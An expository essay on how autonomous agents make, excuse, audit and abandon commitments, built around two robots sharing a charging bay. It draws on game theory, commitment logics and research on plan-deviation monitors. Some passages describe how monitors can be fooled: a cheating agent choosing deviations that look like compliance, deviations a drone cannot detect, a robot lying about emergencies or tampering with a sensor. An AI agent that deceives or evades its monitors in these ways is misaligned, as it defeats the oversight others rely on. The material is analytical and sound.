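An explanation describes something that has already happened, so B can't make it true by acting on it afterwards. The self-committing test therefore doesn't apply, and A can only check whether the explanation is self-signalling.

Suppose B has 100 chances a year to overstay. On 20 of them, a hospital has placed an urgent order. On the other 80, B's owner just wants a fuller battery. Each time, B either leaves on time or stays and sends the message "emergency". If B stays, A decides whether to excuse or penalize it.

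If A excuses every claim, B stays on all 100 occasions and sends the same message each time. The message is true on 20 of them, which is what A would have guessed without it. An honest robot and a lying one are equally likely to send the message, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Farrell and Rabin give the similar example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whether or not she has the ability for it, so her employer learns nothing when she says she does. If A excuses nobody, B has to choose between accepting the penalty and leaving the hospital waiting.

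Adding details to an explanation makes it more believable only if A might check them, because B can invent a ward number and a patient as easily as it can send the word "emergency".

A can sometimes make an excuse self-signalling by changing what follows from it. Suppose B reports a jammed latch, and the depot's rules then have a technician take the robot out of service for an hour. A robot with a jammed latch needs the technician anyway. But if a robot loses 15 points from an hour out of service and gains 10 from a fuller battery, one with a working latch would rather leave on time than lie. This works for faults because the honest robot wants the repair. It doesn't work for the hospital order, because honest and lying robots both want to finish charging and go. In that case, A needs either evidence or a way to make lying leave B worse off.

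### Random audits

A could ring the hospital. Suppose it checks a fraction a of emergency claims, chosen at random. Let g be what B's owner gains from a successful lie, and let F be the penalty for a lie that A discovers, which B pays on top of losing the gain. A lie then brings B's owner (1 − a) × g − a × F on average, so lying doesn't pay if

a ≥ g / (g + F).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, this is 10/50, or one claim in five. At exactly that rate, B is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so A should audit slightly more often. The audits, like forgiveness, have to be random so that B can't predict which claims A will check.

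Suppose each audit costs A 5 and each selfish overstay costs it 10. Leaving aside the real emergencies, which cost A the same under any of these policies, the totals for the year are:

| Policy | Selfish overstays | Audits | Cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse every claim | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| Audit every claim | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Audit one claim in five | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The economics behind this comes from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which considers two people who want to share a risk, such as an investor and the owner of a firm. Only the owner knows how well the firm has done, unless the two pay for an audit. Without an audit, the payment to the investor can't depend on the firm's results, because the owner would always report whichever result required the smallest payment. The best contract without random audits therefore sets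 a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the owner claims to be unable to pay it. Ordinary debt works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. Insurance with a deductible has the same form, because nobody investigates losses too small to claim for.

In the charging bay, this means A should focus its audits on requests for leniency. It does not need to investigate a robot that leaves on time, and it may do well to let very short overstays pass without an explanation.

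Townsend then shows that random audits can do better still. A person caught lying can lose so much that the mere chance of an audit keeps people honest, and each skipped audit saves money. Townsend concedes that this weakens the paper's account of debt and insurance, which assumed that audits were either certain or ruled out. Harsher penalties allow rarer audits. In the excuse game, raising the penalty from 40 to 190 would cut the audit rate from one in five to one in twenty. A bigger favour requires more audits. If a lie could gain B's owner 40 instead of 10, A would have to audit half of all claims at the original penalty of 40.

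In Townsend's model an audit always reveals the truth. If A's audits detected only 80% of lies, A would need to check a quarter of all claims instead of a fifth. Audits may also wrongly penalize honest robots. Suppose the hospital's switchboard wrongly denies 5% of genuine orders. If A audits one claim in five and the penalty is 40, an honest claim has a 1% chance of being penalized, so the average loss is 0.4. If A audits one in twenty and the penalty is 190, the average loss is almost 0.5. The harsher penalty saves A money on audits but doesn't reduce the average loss to honest robots, and the few wrongly penalized lose far more.

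As with the bans on flagged overstays, A has to commit itself in advance to audits that will look wasteful once they deter false claims. If A kept the penalties of 40 and audited only when it expected to profit, it would audit only when more than one claim in eight was false. About three lies a year would then persist alongside the 20 genuine emergencies. Townsend's model avoids this problem because the two sides agree on the audit rules in advance.

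### Evidence and what silence reveals

B could supply proof of its claims instead of leaving A to check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, points out that most theories of communication assume either that the sender can say anything or that it can withhold information but not lie. Kartik's model falls between these extremes: the sender can lie but loses something by doing so. Audits have a similar effect because they attach an expected penalty to lying.

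Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that whatever is withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

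For example, suppose every overstaying robot has a tamper-proof dispatch record that rates the urgency of its next job from 1 to 5, with all ratings equally common. A allows extra minutes in proportion to the urgency it expects. If no robot showed its record, A would assume the average, 3, so robots with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. Only robots rated 1 to 3 would then stay silent, and A would lower its estimate for silent robots to 2. That gives robots with a 3 a reason to show their records, after which the estimate falls to 1.5 and robots with a 2 do the same. In the end only robots with a 1 stay silent, so A can infer their rating without seeing their records.

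Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality. The Duke University lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) list two conditions the result requires: the receiver must know that the sender always has the information, and disclosing it must cost nothing. Either condition could fail at a charging bay.

B might have no record to show, because the hospital telephoned or the logging software was down. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses the possibility of having nothing to disclose to explain why company managers keep quiet about news that would move the share price. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) examines the partial disclosure that results.

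Suppose half of all overstaying robots have no record, whatever the urgency of their job, and cannot prove that they have none. Robots whose records show an urgency of 3, 4 or 5 will still show them. Those with a 1 or a 2 will keep quiet, because A's estimate for a silent robot is now about 2.6. Five of every seven silent robots have no record and two are hiding one, so A would usually be wrong if it assumed that every silent robot was hiding a record. If only one robot in ten lacked a record, the estimate for a silent robot would fall to 1.7, a robot with a 2 would show its record, and nearly two-thirds of the silent robots would be hiding one. A depot could therefore make silence more informative by keeping the records automatically and making sure that everyone knows they exist.

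Evidence may also exist but be private. A dispatch record could reveal a patient's details to another company, or B's customers to a competitor. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, studies managers who hold both kinds of information and disclose selectively. If showing the record harms B as much as three points of urgency help it, even a robot with an urgency of 5 keeps quiet, because showing the record would leave it with the equivalent of 2 and silence gets it 3. A then learns nothing from silence, because every robot is silent.

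A neutral party can sometimes solve this problem. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can collect private information and pass on only part of it. The depot's dispatcher could inspect the hospital order and tell A only whether it was genuine. Software may offer further options. According to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, computer systems could be much better at making their internal workings legible to other agents. A would still need to know that B was actually running the program it showed A.

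### When the relationship is worth more than the lie

If A and B will keep sharing the bay, A can respond to a lie by refusing to accept B's excuses in future. Suppose genuine emergencies come up one day in twenty and an accepted excuse spares B a penalty of 40. Being believed is worth 2 a day to B's owner on average. If the robots expect another 19 days together, B loses 38 by being caught. A lie that gains 10 is not worth telling if A has more than a 26% chance of finding out, perhaps because the hospital mentions that it placed no order. If they expect only four more days, B loses only 8 by being caught, so the lie is worth telling even if A is certain to find out.

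A can credibly threaten to stop listening, because there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which A expects B's messages to mean nothing and so loses nothing by ignoring them. But the threat is weakest against a robot that rarely has real emergencies, because such a robot gains little from being believed. A could threaten to stop sharing the bay altogether, but then A would lose a partner too.

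Messages about intentions raise a harder question, which is whether they can sustain cooperation when noise would otherwise destroy it. In a less generous version of their noisy game, Arechar and colleagues let each player pay 2 to give the other 3 instead of 4, with the same error rate and the same chance of another round. Suppose both players follow the rule of defecting forever after the first defection. Their expected totals depend on whether the rule responds to intentions or to actions:

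| What players can see | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 7.00 | 3.25 |
| Actions only | 3.27 | 3.47 |

If intentions were visible, cooperation would be clearly worthwhile. When players see only actions, too many accidents set off the punishment, and defecting at once gives a slightly higher payoff. Honest messages saying "I meant to cooperate" would in effect make intentions visible. But if A believed every such message, B could defect in every round, call each defection an accident and expect a total of 19.

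When both players see the same noisy signal, cheap talk adds no pure-strategy equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium, each player can already work out from the shared history what the other was supposed to intend. An honest message therefore adds nothing, and a player that had deviated would send the same message as one that had not. Arechar and colleagues note that the same holds for all equilibria in which players base their choices only on public information. When they wrote, nobody had determined how cheap talk affects the wider set of equilibria in which players randomise and also use private information.

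In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved that talk can help when each player has its own signal. By reporting what they saw, players build a common record that they can use to coordinate rewards and punishments. A and B lacked such a record when A's sensor was wrong. Cartels have held hearings for a similar purpose.

The reports still have to be honest. One way to remove the incentive to lie is to ensure that a robot's report never affects its own treatment. With three robots at the depot, for instance, A's report about B could decide whether B loses a turn to C. A would then gain nothing by accusing B falsely, but it would also have no incentive to make the effort to report accurately.

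## What theory says about leaving a commitment

A and B could agree in advance on when either of them may drop a plan, instead of arguing about excuses afterwards. Theorists have worked out several such rules. One lets an agent stop once its goal no longer makes sense, provided it tells its partners. Another requires it to get permission from the party it made the commitment to. A third lets it leave at any time if it pays a penalty.

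### Joint intention and the duty to notify

Two drivers in a convoy are acting together, while drivers in ordinary traffic only coordinate by following the rules of the road. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argues that the difference lies in certain mental states that team members share. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows what happens to a convoy whose drivers lack these states.

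Suppose one driver leads another until the follower knows the way home. Each intends to drive in convoy as long as the other does, and both know it. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, nothing in this agreement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also break up because one driver misreads the other. When the leader makes a turn, the follower may decide that he is lost and make other plans. When the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may assume that she knows the way and drive on.

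Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment so that one agent's private discovery does not end it. At the start, both agents want to reach the goal and believe that it has not been reached. From then on, each agent either keeps the goal or, after privately finding out that it has been reached or is impossible, adopts the goal of making that known. This continues until the agents have what logicians call a mutual belief that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, meaning that both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

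An agent that discovers the goal is hopeless can stop working on it but must tell its partner. A partner that hears nothing should carry on, even if it suspects the other has given up, because it can count on being told. If either could quit as soon as it had doubts, the first misunderstanding would end the project. In *Teamwork*, agents accept the effort of keeping each other informed so that their shared work can survive such misunderstandings.

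At the charging bay, this rule works well for the jammed latch. B can't leave, so it may stop trying, but it must tell A at once. The rule doesn't permit B to put the hospital order first, because B could still leave at 10:00 and A still needs the bay, so the goal is neither achieved, impossible nor irrelevant. A and B would have to build that exception into their agreement. The formal definition allows this, because a commitment can depend on a further condition and lapse once both agents believe that the condition has failed. For example, A and B could commit to the timetable for as long as no hospital urgently needs either of them.

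The theory assumes that messages can always get through. If B's message might be lost, B needs a confirmation from A, but A can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, and no number of further messages produces full mutual belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows that agents can act jointly without full mutual belief, and proposes a weaker condition, tied to the agents' actions, that is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint action.

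Distrust is a bigger obstacle for a monitor. If A suspects B, or merely believes that B thinks A suspects it, the two have no mutual belief in a shared goal and therefore no joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues accept this consequence and add that their account offers no way to detect deception. The account suits agents that are already on the same side. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* presents an example, STEAM, a teamwork program in which joint commitments determine when team members communicate. But A and B belong to different companies. B's duty to warn A may have a simpler source, since the philosopher Bratman (2008) doubts that acting together creates obligations by itself and traces them mostly to promises, assurances and reliance.

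### Conventions for reconsidering

In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings objects that Cohen and Levesque built a single set of exit conditions into the definition of commitment. Jennings separates the commitment, a pledge to do something, from the convention, which specifies when an agent should reconsider the pledge and what it must do then. Agents can then make the same pledge under different conventions.

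In one of Jennings's examples, meant for networks that can carry few messages, an agent that abandons a goal must tell every agent that cannot proceed unless that goal is met. It tells agents that would just have benefited only if the network has spare capacity. At the depot, B would have to warn A, which needs the bay, but perhaps not a robot that would only have gained an earlier turn after A. The minimum is stricter for teams, where each member must tell all the others when its own commitment changes and must reconsider the joint effort when another member's does.

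A more elaborate convention separates the goal from the plan. If the agreed plan fails, the team looks for another plan with the same members, then for one with different members, and gives up the goal only if it finds neither. Under this convention, a jammed latch would end the 10:00 handover but not the effort to get A charged in time for its deliveries.

Agents also have to decide how readily to reconsider. Jennings reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which software agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than those that reconsidered often. In these experiments, a more sophisticated convention became more valuable when the environment changed quickly. Ideally, both sides should know which convention is in use. If A had known that B gives way to hospitals, it would have planned for the possibility of B staying past 10:00.

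### The life of a commitment

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) avoids the problem of mutual belief by treating a commitment as a relation between agents instead of a state of their minds. A professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed from that moment, even before the student reads it, and anyone who produces the letter can prove the commitment. This suits a monitor, which can read agents' messages but can't observe what they believe.

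In Singh's definition, a debtor owes a creditor some outcome within a group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Later work writes the triggering condition separately. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, the debtor commits to bringing about one thing if another holds, so B might commit to clearing the bay at 10:00 if A books it by 9:30. Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment:

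| Step | Who can take it | Example at the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | B tells A that it will clear the bay by 10:00 |
| Discharge | The debtor, by bringing about the outcome | B leaves on time |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it | B withdraws its commitment |
| Release | The creditor or the group | A tells B that it can stay |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | A tow vehicle agrees to clear the bay for B |
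| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | A passes its claim on the bay to robot C |

Whether B has discharged its commitment depends on the facts. Singh points out that committing to turn the sky green is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor. If B committed to clearing the bay, it can't discharge that commitment by tampering with A's sensor.

Delegation needs the new debtor's consent, because one agent can't commit another. If B announces that the tow vehicle will clear the bay, the tow vehicle isn't committed to doing so unless it agrees. Even then, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible in Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), so A can still complain to B if the bay isn't clear.

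In the later version of the life cycle, B can end the commitment by withdrawing at 9:00, before A has booked, but withdrawing after A has booked violates it. Singh's 1999 paper gives the group more say over the rules for cancelling. The group might forbid it, allow it at will, or allow it only if the agents also cancel some related commitment.

### Why the creditor holds the power to release

Cancelling and releasing both let B stay, but in a release the other side makes the decision. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent can be released by the creditor (the party it made the promise to), anyone the creditor has named to decide, or anyone the operator's policy authorises. Suppose an office assistant has promised Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Alice's manager can't release the assistant from that promise unless a policy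 authorises it, even though the manager outranks her. A junior colleague can if Alice has asked them to decide in her absence, but they may have no say over the assistant's next promise.

One reason to give this power to the creditor is that A arranged its deliveries around B's departure. A will bear the loss if B stays, and A knows best whether it still needs the bay. If rank decided instead, promises would be worth little, because B's fleet manager could release B from any promise to A whenever B's company found it inconvenient. A would then have only a statement of what B's company currently intends. Rank also can't settle the question when debtor and creditor work for different companies and have no common superior.

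The depot's dispatcher can release B because Singh lets the group, as well as the creditor, release an agent from a commitment, and the depot's rules put the dispatcher in charge of time in the bay. If those rules covered only unbooked time, the dispatcher's permission would not release B from its commitment to A, however senior the dispatcher was. A's customers also lose if B overstays, but they can't release B because B promised them nothing.

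Wei and colleagues also distinguish a release from messages that resemble one, which language models often fail to do. If robot C reports that A no longer needs the bay, this is only evidence that A has released B, so B should ask A. Anyone can report a fact, so C needs no standing to report that the charger is about to shut down, but B should check whether it is true. If A releases B, and C then says that the original plan is back on, the release still holds because C never had standing over the commitment.

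### Paying to leave

A and B could instead write a contract that lists every event that would excuse B. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, see three problems with this. The parties rarely know all the relevant events in advance. The list grows very quickly, since combinations of events matter too. And if only B can observe an event, B may lie about it.

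Sandholm and Lesser propose a levelled-commitment contract, which either side can leave at any time by paying the other a fixed fee. The higher the fee, the stronger the commitment. Suppose B can stay past 10:00 by paying A 15, and that an overstay costs A 10:

| B's reason for staying | Worth to B | B's choice | B's net gain | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent hospital order | 40 | Pays and stays | 25 | 5 |
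| Fuller battery | 10 | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Less urgent pharmacy order | 12 | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Fuller battery, rich owner | 20 | Pays and stays | 5 | 5 |

B will pay the fee to leave for the hospital order but not for the ordinary temptation, because B knows what is at stake in each case. A therefore doesn't need an explanation from B or an audit, such as a call to the hospital.

But with a fee, whether B stays depends on how much it is willing to pay, whatever the reason. The pharmacy order is a real need and is worth more to B than the overstay costs A, but the fee still deters B from staying. Both robots would have gained if B had stayed for a price of 11. The rich owner doesn't need the extra time but buys it anyway.

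In that case, the 15 more than covers A's loss. But suppose A has its own urgent delivery one day and would lose 30 from an overstay. The rich owner still pays 15 for something worth 20. B gains 5 and A loses 15 even after the fee, so together they lose 10. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that the agent that leaves may gain less than the other loses. A fee of 30 would protect A on such days, but on all other days it would deter B from overstaying for any need worth less than 30.

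The fee could instead be based on the actual loss. When the American telecommunications regulator auctioned radio frequencies, bidders could withdraw a winning bid, but had to make up the difference if the item later sold for less. This protected the seller, although bidders couldn't know beforehand what withdrawing would cost them. At the bay, only A knows how much it loses from an overstay, so it would have a reason to exaggerate.

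Another difficulty arises if both sides can withdraw from the contract. Suppose A would also owe 15 for giving up its slot, and B, for which staying is worth 20, has to decide first. If B pays its own fee of 15 to stay, it gains 5. If B waits and A then gives up the slot, B can stay without paying and collects A's fee, gaining 35 in total. If A doesn't give up the slot, B has to leave and gains nothing. B should therefore wait if the chance that A will withdraw is above 5/35, or one in seven. When both sides reason like this, they can keep the contract even though each would have been better off paying to withdraw.

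Even so, Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can give both sides a higher expected payoff than a binding contract, and can enable deals that at least one side would refuse if they were binding. Mitsubishi has used levelled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

They also suggest fees that rise with time, mainly to stop agents from endlessly making and dropping contracts. A rising fee would also reward early notice. If withdrawing cost 5 at 9:00 and 15 at 9:58, a robot that learned of the pharmacy order at 9:00 would pay 5 and stay. A robot that merely wanted a fuller battery would do the same, but A would have an hour to find another bay and might lose less than 5.

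Some trade treaties contain a provision of this kind, called an escape clause. Governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but a struggling industry may later press one of them for protection. The clause lets that government raise its barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty set in advance. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that set barriers repeatedly without knowing how strong future pressure will be. It finds that escape clauses make cooperation more durable and agreements easier to reach, because governments know they are not locked into one division of the gains.

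If a government lost nothing by invoking the escape clause, it could do so even when under no unusual pressure. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies treaty design when each government alone knows how much pressure it is under. A is in a similar position because it can't see how urgent B's order is.

An escape clause also leaves the agreement in force. If A and B had one, B could pay to overstay today, and both would return to the timetable tomorrow. A would have no reason to retaliate, so the hospital order wouldn't set off the alternating punishments of tit-for-tat. A would only need to check whether B had paid, which is far easier than checking whether there was an emergency. A would still need a way to collect from a robot that overstays and refuses to pay, such as a deposit held by the depot.

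### Four questions for a monitor

When no fee settles the matter, these theories suggest four questions about a deviation:

- Did a reason that the parties recognise actually hold?
- Did someone with standing agree?
- Did the agent give notice as early as it could?
- Was the departure no larger than the reason required?

The questions about reasons and notice come from joint intention theory and Jennings's conventions, and the question about standing comes from Singh. The question about size reflects two rules that limit how far an agent may depart from a commitment. An escape clause suspends an obligation only temporarily, and a team whose plan fails looks for another plan before giving up the goal. A monitor that asks only one of these questions can reach the wrong conclusion.

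A recognised reason may hold and still be a poor excuse. In the case of the bad arithmetic, B could not have had the charge it needed by 10:00, and impossibility is among the most widely recognised reasons. But keeping the promise was already impossible when B made it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises of this kind in *Empty Commitments*, such as an offer to remind a user tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. Whether a promise is empty depends on what the agent could do when it made the promise, so A can check before relying on it, in this case by asking for B's battery level. Conversely, if B stays put because someone has collapsed in front of it, it has a good reason even though nobody put that reason on a list.

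Agreement from someone with standing doesn't prove that a plan change was justified, because the agent may have lied to get it. For example, B could invent a hospital order, and A, believing it, could tell B to stay. Lack of agreement doesn't prove defection either. If a real order arrives at 9:58 while A is out of radio range, B can't ask A, even though A would have said yes.

Early notice does not make a departure acceptable either. B could announce at 8:00 that it will stay until 10:30 because its owner likes a full battery. The notice is prompt and honest, but B still benefits itself by leaving A worse off. Late notice may be innocent, since the power cut that traps B in the bay could also disable its radio. A warning at 9:58 is prompt if the hospital rang at 9:57 and very late if it rang at 9:00, so A needs the time stamp on the order as much as the one on the message.

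The length of an overstay can also mislead. If B needs fifteen extra minutes for the hospital order and stays for forty, the order looks like a pretext, but the other twenty-five minutes may have harmed nobody if A got the warning and booked another bay until 11:00. Or B might stay for exactly fifteen minutes while a fully charged robot from the same company stands idle next to it, in which case B didn't need to take the order.

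Agreement alone justifies the change if whoever gave it had standing and knew the facts, because a creditor can give up its claim for any reason or none. Without agreement, A should look for satisfactory answers to all three of the other questions. An agent that had a real emergency but didn't send a warning has let A down, and A should ask it for better messages rather than ban it as a defector.

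The questions don't help when the parties disagree about what the agent promised. If B's operators meant only that charging would stop at 10:00, they think B kept its word, so they saw no need to give notice and have no justification to offer. A has to establish what B committed to before it can ask whether B was entitled to leave the commitment. A monitor that waits for a deviation will also miss bad faith in an agent that does its part. Jennings gives the example of an orchestra musician who means to play his own part properly and also to make the visiting conductor look ridiculous.

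## Simulations of software agents that detect, explain and punish deviations

Before A can ask B for a reason, A has to notice that B has departed from its plan. This is easy when A can see B, as when a robot is sitting in a bay at 10:00, but many agents work out of each other's sight. Since the 1990s, researchers have built software that watches other agents for departures. They have also simulated groups of agents that explain their departures or punish each other for them.

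### Teammates that no longer agree

In one run of a military training simulator, three software-controlled helicopters, a scout and two attackers, were to fly to a way-point. The attackers would then land and wait while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so the helicopter didn't register the way-point and kept flying with the scout. In another run, an attacker missed the scout's radio message and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two continued the mission. None of the software pilots detected a problem, because each treated the others' silence as a sign that all was well. People watching such runs usually spotted the trouble quickly, even without knowing the cause, because they could see that one attacker had landed and the other hadn't.

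*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) describes a similar monitor, applied to a team of three helicopters. It checks whether the relations between agents are as they should be, which for a team mainly means that all members are carrying out the same team plan. For each helicopter, the monitor lists every plan in its library that fits what the helicopter is visibly doing. A helicopter that has landed may be waiting at the waypoint, or headquarters may have ordered it to halt. A scout flying ahead may be scouting, or may still be on its way to the waypoint. With two possible plans for each helicopter, there are eight combinations. The monitor picks the one with the fewest different plans, on the assumption that teammates are trying to agree. If the helicopters are on different team plans even in that combination, it reports a failure.

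The monitor then looks for the belief on which the agents differ. In the way-point case, the attacker with the broken sensor can run the monitor itself. It sees its teammate land to wait, which a pilot does only after detecting the way-point, so it can conclude that it has missed the way-point, and land too. The agent that noticed the deviation was also the one that had deviated. Likewise, when A finds B in the bay, A should consider that its own clock may be fast.

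Kaminka and Tambe show that a single monitor watching the whole team can guarantee either no false alarms or no missed failures, but not both. If it picks the most harmonious reading of what the pilots are doing, it raises no false alarms, because a disagreement that appears even in that reading must be real, provided that the pilots' actual plans are among those the monitor considered. However, it misses failures that happen to look like agreement. If it picks the least harmonious reading, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe get both guarantees when the teammates monitor each other, even if each agent watches only certain key teammates and makes a single, possibly wrong guess about what each one is doing. It helps that each pilot knows its own plan for certain and that only one of them has to notice the disagreement.

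Detecting a failure is easier than explaining it. In all five variants of the missed-message case, the scout correctly judged whether the team was still coordinated. In one variant, though, it concluded that headquarters had ordered both attackers to halt, when its own message had never reached them. The scout only needed to repeat its message, but such an order would have justified the attackers in staying where they were.

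It is reasonable to assume that teammates are trying to agree, but risky to assume the same of strangers. A cheating agent could choose deviations that look like compliance, and a monitor that always favored the interpretation with the most agreement would miss them. Kaminka and Tambe's monitor also doesn't check whether the team is making progress. If the scout searches forever for an enemy that isn't there, all three pilots still agree on the plan, so the monitor reports nothing.

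### Steps that lead away from the goal

The detector built by Pereira and colleagues checks whether an agent is making progress toward its goal. It must be given the goal and observe every action. In one of their examples, a truck must take a box to an airport, where a plane collects it and flies it to another city. Any successful plan must make certain facts true along the way, such as the box being in the truck and later in the plane. Planning researchers call these facts landmarks. After each action, the detector estimates how many steps remain and identifies which actions would bring the nearest landmarks closer. It counts an action as unhelpful only if the estimated number of remaining steps has grown and the action wasn't one of those it had identified. It requires both signs because the estimates can be wrong.

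Suppose the truck picks up the box, unloads it, drives to another location, comes back, reloads the box and delivers it. This takes twelve actions, four more than the shortest plan. Two of the twelve, the unloading and the drive away, increase the estimated distance. If A tolerates 30% unhelpful actions and judges the truck after its first four, it finds that two were unhelpful and concludes that the truck has given up. If A waits until the end, it finds only two unhelpful actions in twelve, and the box has arrived. A therefore has to choose when to judge as well as how much to tolerate.

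The detector doesn't need a tolerance when an action has made the goal impossible. If a robot uses up something that the goal depends on and that no later action can replace, it can no longer keep its commitment. In tests on a range of standard planning problems, the detector caught nearly all abandoned commitments. It doesn't identify why an agent abandoned a commitment, and Pereira and colleagues point out that an agent may drop one to keep another that is more important.

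Often a monitor can't see the other agent's actions. *Detection of Plan Deviation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Banerjee, Loscalzo and Thompson, 2016) simulates two drones searching a grid of sixteen cells for a target. The drones can't see each other and communicate only when one finds the target, but each knows the other's plan and can work out what it should have heard by now if the other were following it. Each drone's software starts by assuming a 90% chance that the other drone follows its plan at each step, and divides the remaining 10% equally among the actions that would violate the plan. It then revises these probabilities repeatedly until they best explain what its own drone has observed.

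In the first test, drone 2 reached the target but failed to send the signal. Drone 1 later came across the target on its own route, and the software correctly inferred that drone 2 had failed to report it. In the second test, drone 2 took a wrong turn, found the target by accident and signalled. Drone 1 set out for the place where drone 2 should have been and found the target on the way. Drone 1 concluded that drone 2 had strayed, not that it had sent a false signal.

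The second test also showed that the software can become confident in one explanation when the evidence supports another equally well. Drone 2 could have gone astray at its first step or its second, and drone 1's observations fitted both. For two rounds of calculation, the software gave each explanation a probability of about one half. A tiny imbalance then grew until the software settled firmly on one, which happened to be correct. Drone 1 also cannot detect some deviations. Drone 2 could wait in one cell for two steps, skip two cells it was supposed to search and still reach the target on time, and drone 1 would observe the same thing as if drone 2 had searched them.

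The software treats all wrong actions as equally suspect, regardless of which would benefit the other drone. That is reasonable for two drones with the same owner. If drone 2 belonged to a competitor, there would be more reason to suspect a false signal that sent drone 1 to the wrong part of the grid.

### Deciding what is worth an alert

A person who supervises many agents can have too much information. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built an assistant for army commanders whose units send in their positions several times a second. In a ninety-minute simulated battle, the network delivered more than 45,000 events. If the assistant had reported every departure from the plan, the commander would have stopped reading its messages.

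Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of a piece of information from the value of an alert about it. Information is valuable if it could change a decision. An alert also interrupts the person, so it may not be worth sending when they are busy with something more urgent. An alert can equally be worth sending when the information is old, because the person may have forgotten it and be about to need it. They found these values impossible to calculate exactly, so the assistant relies on rules of thumb that users can adjust:

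- It ignores a unit that is less than 30 seconds behind schedule or less than 150 metres out of position. A plan that needs close timing can reduce the 30 seconds to 10.
- After warning that a unit is at risk from friendly fire, it doesn't repeat the warning for two minutes. If the problem gets worse, it may send another alert, usually with a lower priority.
- It assumes that the commander may have forgotten any alert more than twelve minutes old.

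In the simulated battle, the battalion commander's assistant issued 73 alerts in ninety minutes, and military experts judged fewer than 10% of them unwanted. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this with a children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an alert can be true and still not be worth sending. Most of the assistant's alerts concerned the enemy, and only five were about units that were late or out of position, which is too few to judge how well it handles departures from a plan.

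The assistant leaves the commander to judge whether a late unit had a good reason, and the commander can ask the unit. The assistant also depends on honest position reports. Wilkins and colleagues can trust these reports because the units are on their own side, but at the depot, B's owner would be reporting on its own robot.

### The intention behind a move

Unlike these monitors, the agent that Mahadew and Shock (2026) designed in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* tries to work out whether a deviation was deliberate. It plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which each intended move has a fixed chance of turning into its opposite. The agent knows this chance, learns from experience how the other player responds, and estimates after every round what the other player meant to do.

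Suppose one move in ten goes wrong and A is 95% sure that B means to cooperate. B then appears to defect. The probability that B meant to cooperate and slipped is 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, and the probability that it meant to defect and succeeded is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. A should therefore still be 68% sure that B meant to cooperate. If A had initially been only 85% sure, it should now be only 39% sure. A should still think a slip more likely than defection if its initial confidence was above 90%, or more generally above one minus the error rate.

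Mahadew and Shock extend this to several rounds. Let p be the probability that the other player continues to cooperate from one round to the next, ε the error rate and h the number of rounds the agent plans ahead. The agent can put up to

k* = ½ × [h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down,

apparent defections in h rounds down to accident. The formula compares only two explanations, that the other player meant to cooperate in all h rounds or that it meant to defect in all of them. When two of these agents played each other and planned five rounds ahead, they had learned the following values by round 500:

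| Error rate | Chance of continued cooperation per round | Chance over five rounds | Defections put down to accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 79.0% | 2 |
| 10% | 90.7% | 61.4% | 2 |
| 15% | 76.1% | 25.5% | 2 |

The critical noise level is the point where the five-round figure drops below one half, which happens between error rates of 10% and 15%. In the same range, mutual cooperation between the two agents collapsed to 25% of rounds, which is what two players choosing at random would achieve. They hadn't lost the ability to recognise accidents. Even at an error rate of 15%, the formula would correctly excuse a player that meant to cooperate throughout 97% of the time. But by then the other agent often did mean to defect, because it was retaliating for something. Each agent read the other's intention correctly, and this kept the retaliation going. (The probabilities in the table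 come from the same games, so they describe the collapse better than they predict it.)

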